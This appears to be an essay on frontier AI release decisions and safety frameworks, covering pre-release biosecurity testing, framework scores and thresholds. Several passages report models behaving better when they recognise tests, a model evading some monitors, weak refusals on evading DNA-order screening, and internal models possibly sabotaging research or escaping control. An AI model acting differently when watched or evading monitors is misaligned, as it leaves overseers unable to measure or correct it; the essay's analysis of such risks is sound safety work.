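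Outside testing led to at least one repair before launch. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, received early versions on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI had switched off the separate biological filters on one version to see whether the model itself would refuse. One test asked the model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 2.1%, whereas earlier models tested in this way had refused every time.

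OpenAI supplied a new version on 6 November, which refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public launch. Versions with all safeguards on had refused every such request throughout, so the weakness would not have exposed ordinary users immediately. The weakness still mattered because attackers can sometimes get past filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

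This is a good example of what testing before release can achieve. But a perfect score on the original requests could reflect tuning to those requests, so a test on new ones that OpenAI had not seen would have been stronger evidence.

### What a test proves if the model recognises it

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too good. Suppose that it takes an improper action in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. These figures are again invented. The measured failure rate would be:

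0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0% = 0.4%

The developer would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of five. A result with no failures is misleading in the same way. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model had recognised all but 600 of them as tests, only those 600 would be evidence about its normal behaviour, and the bound would be 0.5%.

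A developer can't simply remove the tests a model recognises, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra has already done this. OpenAI could rely more on replays of real work, which look less like tests, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra includes forecasts based on replaying OpenAI staff's use of a coding tool. But the better a model gets at distinguishing tests from real use, the less any test before release can show, and the more safety depends on monitoring afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade some monitors is therefore worrying when combined with its awareness of tests.

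### What justified the launch

The system card's short justification is that OpenAI had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" and had strengthened its internal security against malicious people and misbehaving models. The safeguards matter because the framework allows a Critical model to be released if they are sufficient. But "strongest yet" only compares them with OpenAI's earlier safeguards. To judge the residual risk, an outsider would need to know how often a determined attacker gets past them and what damage could follow.

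The Critical rating itself seems justified. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The institute had turned the model's safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model extra access. The test is evidence of how dangerous the model could be without safeguards, but the risk to the public depends largely on those safeguards.

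OpenAI had some good reasons to release the model. It had found and disclosed the main faults, outside testers had seen the model, and GPT-6 Astra, with the same cybersecurity rating, was already public. But the last reason is a marginal-risk argument, which would justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before. Customers also had less to lose from a delay, because they already had a capable model. A few more weeks of work on monitoring would have been a modest precaution by the ALARP test, unless the new model brought large and urgent benefits.

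### Models that companies hold back

Anthropic had made a more cautious choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

This staged release to a small group reduced the number of potential attackers and gave access first to those who could use it to protect everyone else. It also gave large companies an advantage over small ones, and Anthropic chose who got access. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers hacking, so a company's framework may be a poor guide to its most important release decision.

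Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

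"Many" is not a measured share, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But they have seen tests that outsiders have not, and the GPT-4o update showed that informal unease can be right even when the scores look good. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, since a model can sabotage research or escape control without being released. But keeping a model internal does protect the public from some other harms, such as bad advice.

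### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the research organisation SaferAI, assessed all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

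| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

If a company adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion, it would score 54% overall, three times the median. This is the study's most useful result because it is evidence against the objection that the criteria demand the impossible. Each of those practices already exists in some company's framework. But a score of 54% is still well short of what the researchers expect from a high-risk industry.

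Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders cannot easily tell if it later lowers its standards. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

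The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and their actual practices may be better or worse. Scoring also involves judgment, and the criteria draw on an ideal framework from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. Anthropic's score of 34% predates the February rewrite of its framework, so it may no longer apply. A low score is strong evidence that a company has made few commitments outsiders can hold it to, but weaker evidence that its models are dangerous.

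The California law may encourage vague frameworks. If a company can be fined for violating its own framework, it has a reason to write "may consider pausing" instead of "will pause". Minimum legal requirements for what a framework contains would reduce that incentive.

### Capability as a proxy for risk

Ziosi and colleagues warn in their April 2026 review that new safety practices for the most capable models often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. Using capability as a proxy for risk is a clear example, because a capability threshold mainly shows what a model could do if misused, not how likely that misuse is.

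Take a model that can plan a serious cyberattack. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would try to use it for this and that its safeguards fail in 1% of those attempts. With 100 million users, the expected number of attackers who succeed in getting help is:

100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 10

With 1,000 users, it is 0.0001, even before the developer vets them. Both releases would have the same capability rating, although one is 100,000 times riskier by this invented calculation. The rating can also understate risk, since a model with modest abilities can be dangerous to a vulnerable person.

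Companies use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk because they can test abilities before release, whereas nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an AI-assisted attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, suggested a compromise in which a company first states how much risk is too much, for example by limiting the increase in the probability of a certain amount of economic damage. It then uses that limit to set capability thresholds, which mainly determine its release decisions. The estimates would be rough, but critics could at least see and challenge the assumptions connecting ability to harm.

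### Who should set the thresholds?

Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk other people should accept in return for better software. Koessler and colleagues thought that regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to set risk thresholds. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Anthropic now says that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

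The public could take part more directly in decisions about release thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Experts could tell a similar panel what a model can do, how uncertain they are and who would benefit, and the panel would recommend how much risk to allow.

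British nuclear regulation offers a precedent. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. The numerical limits described in the first section came from that work. Members of the public could see the numbers and object to them, although few did any calculations themselves.

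Public input has limits. People find it hard to think consistently about very small probabilities, and companies can't reveal every detail of a biological test without helping people who would misuse it. A panel in one country also can't consent for people elsewhere who would share the consequences of a pandemic. A process that took four years would be far too slow for companies that release a new model every few months, but a panel could set a general tolerance every year or two and leave experts to apply it to each release. The case for public input is even stronger for everyday harms, because parents, patients and people who have lived through a crisis know things that developers don't, and little of the information needs to be secret.

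### The White House deadlines

The United States has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord also covers current systems.

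Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The content of those standards will matter more than the auditors' independence. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were right. An auditor working in the same way could confirm that the chief executive had signed a risk report before a launch. To confirm that the remaining risk was acceptable, the auditor would need a limit already set by the standards or the company.
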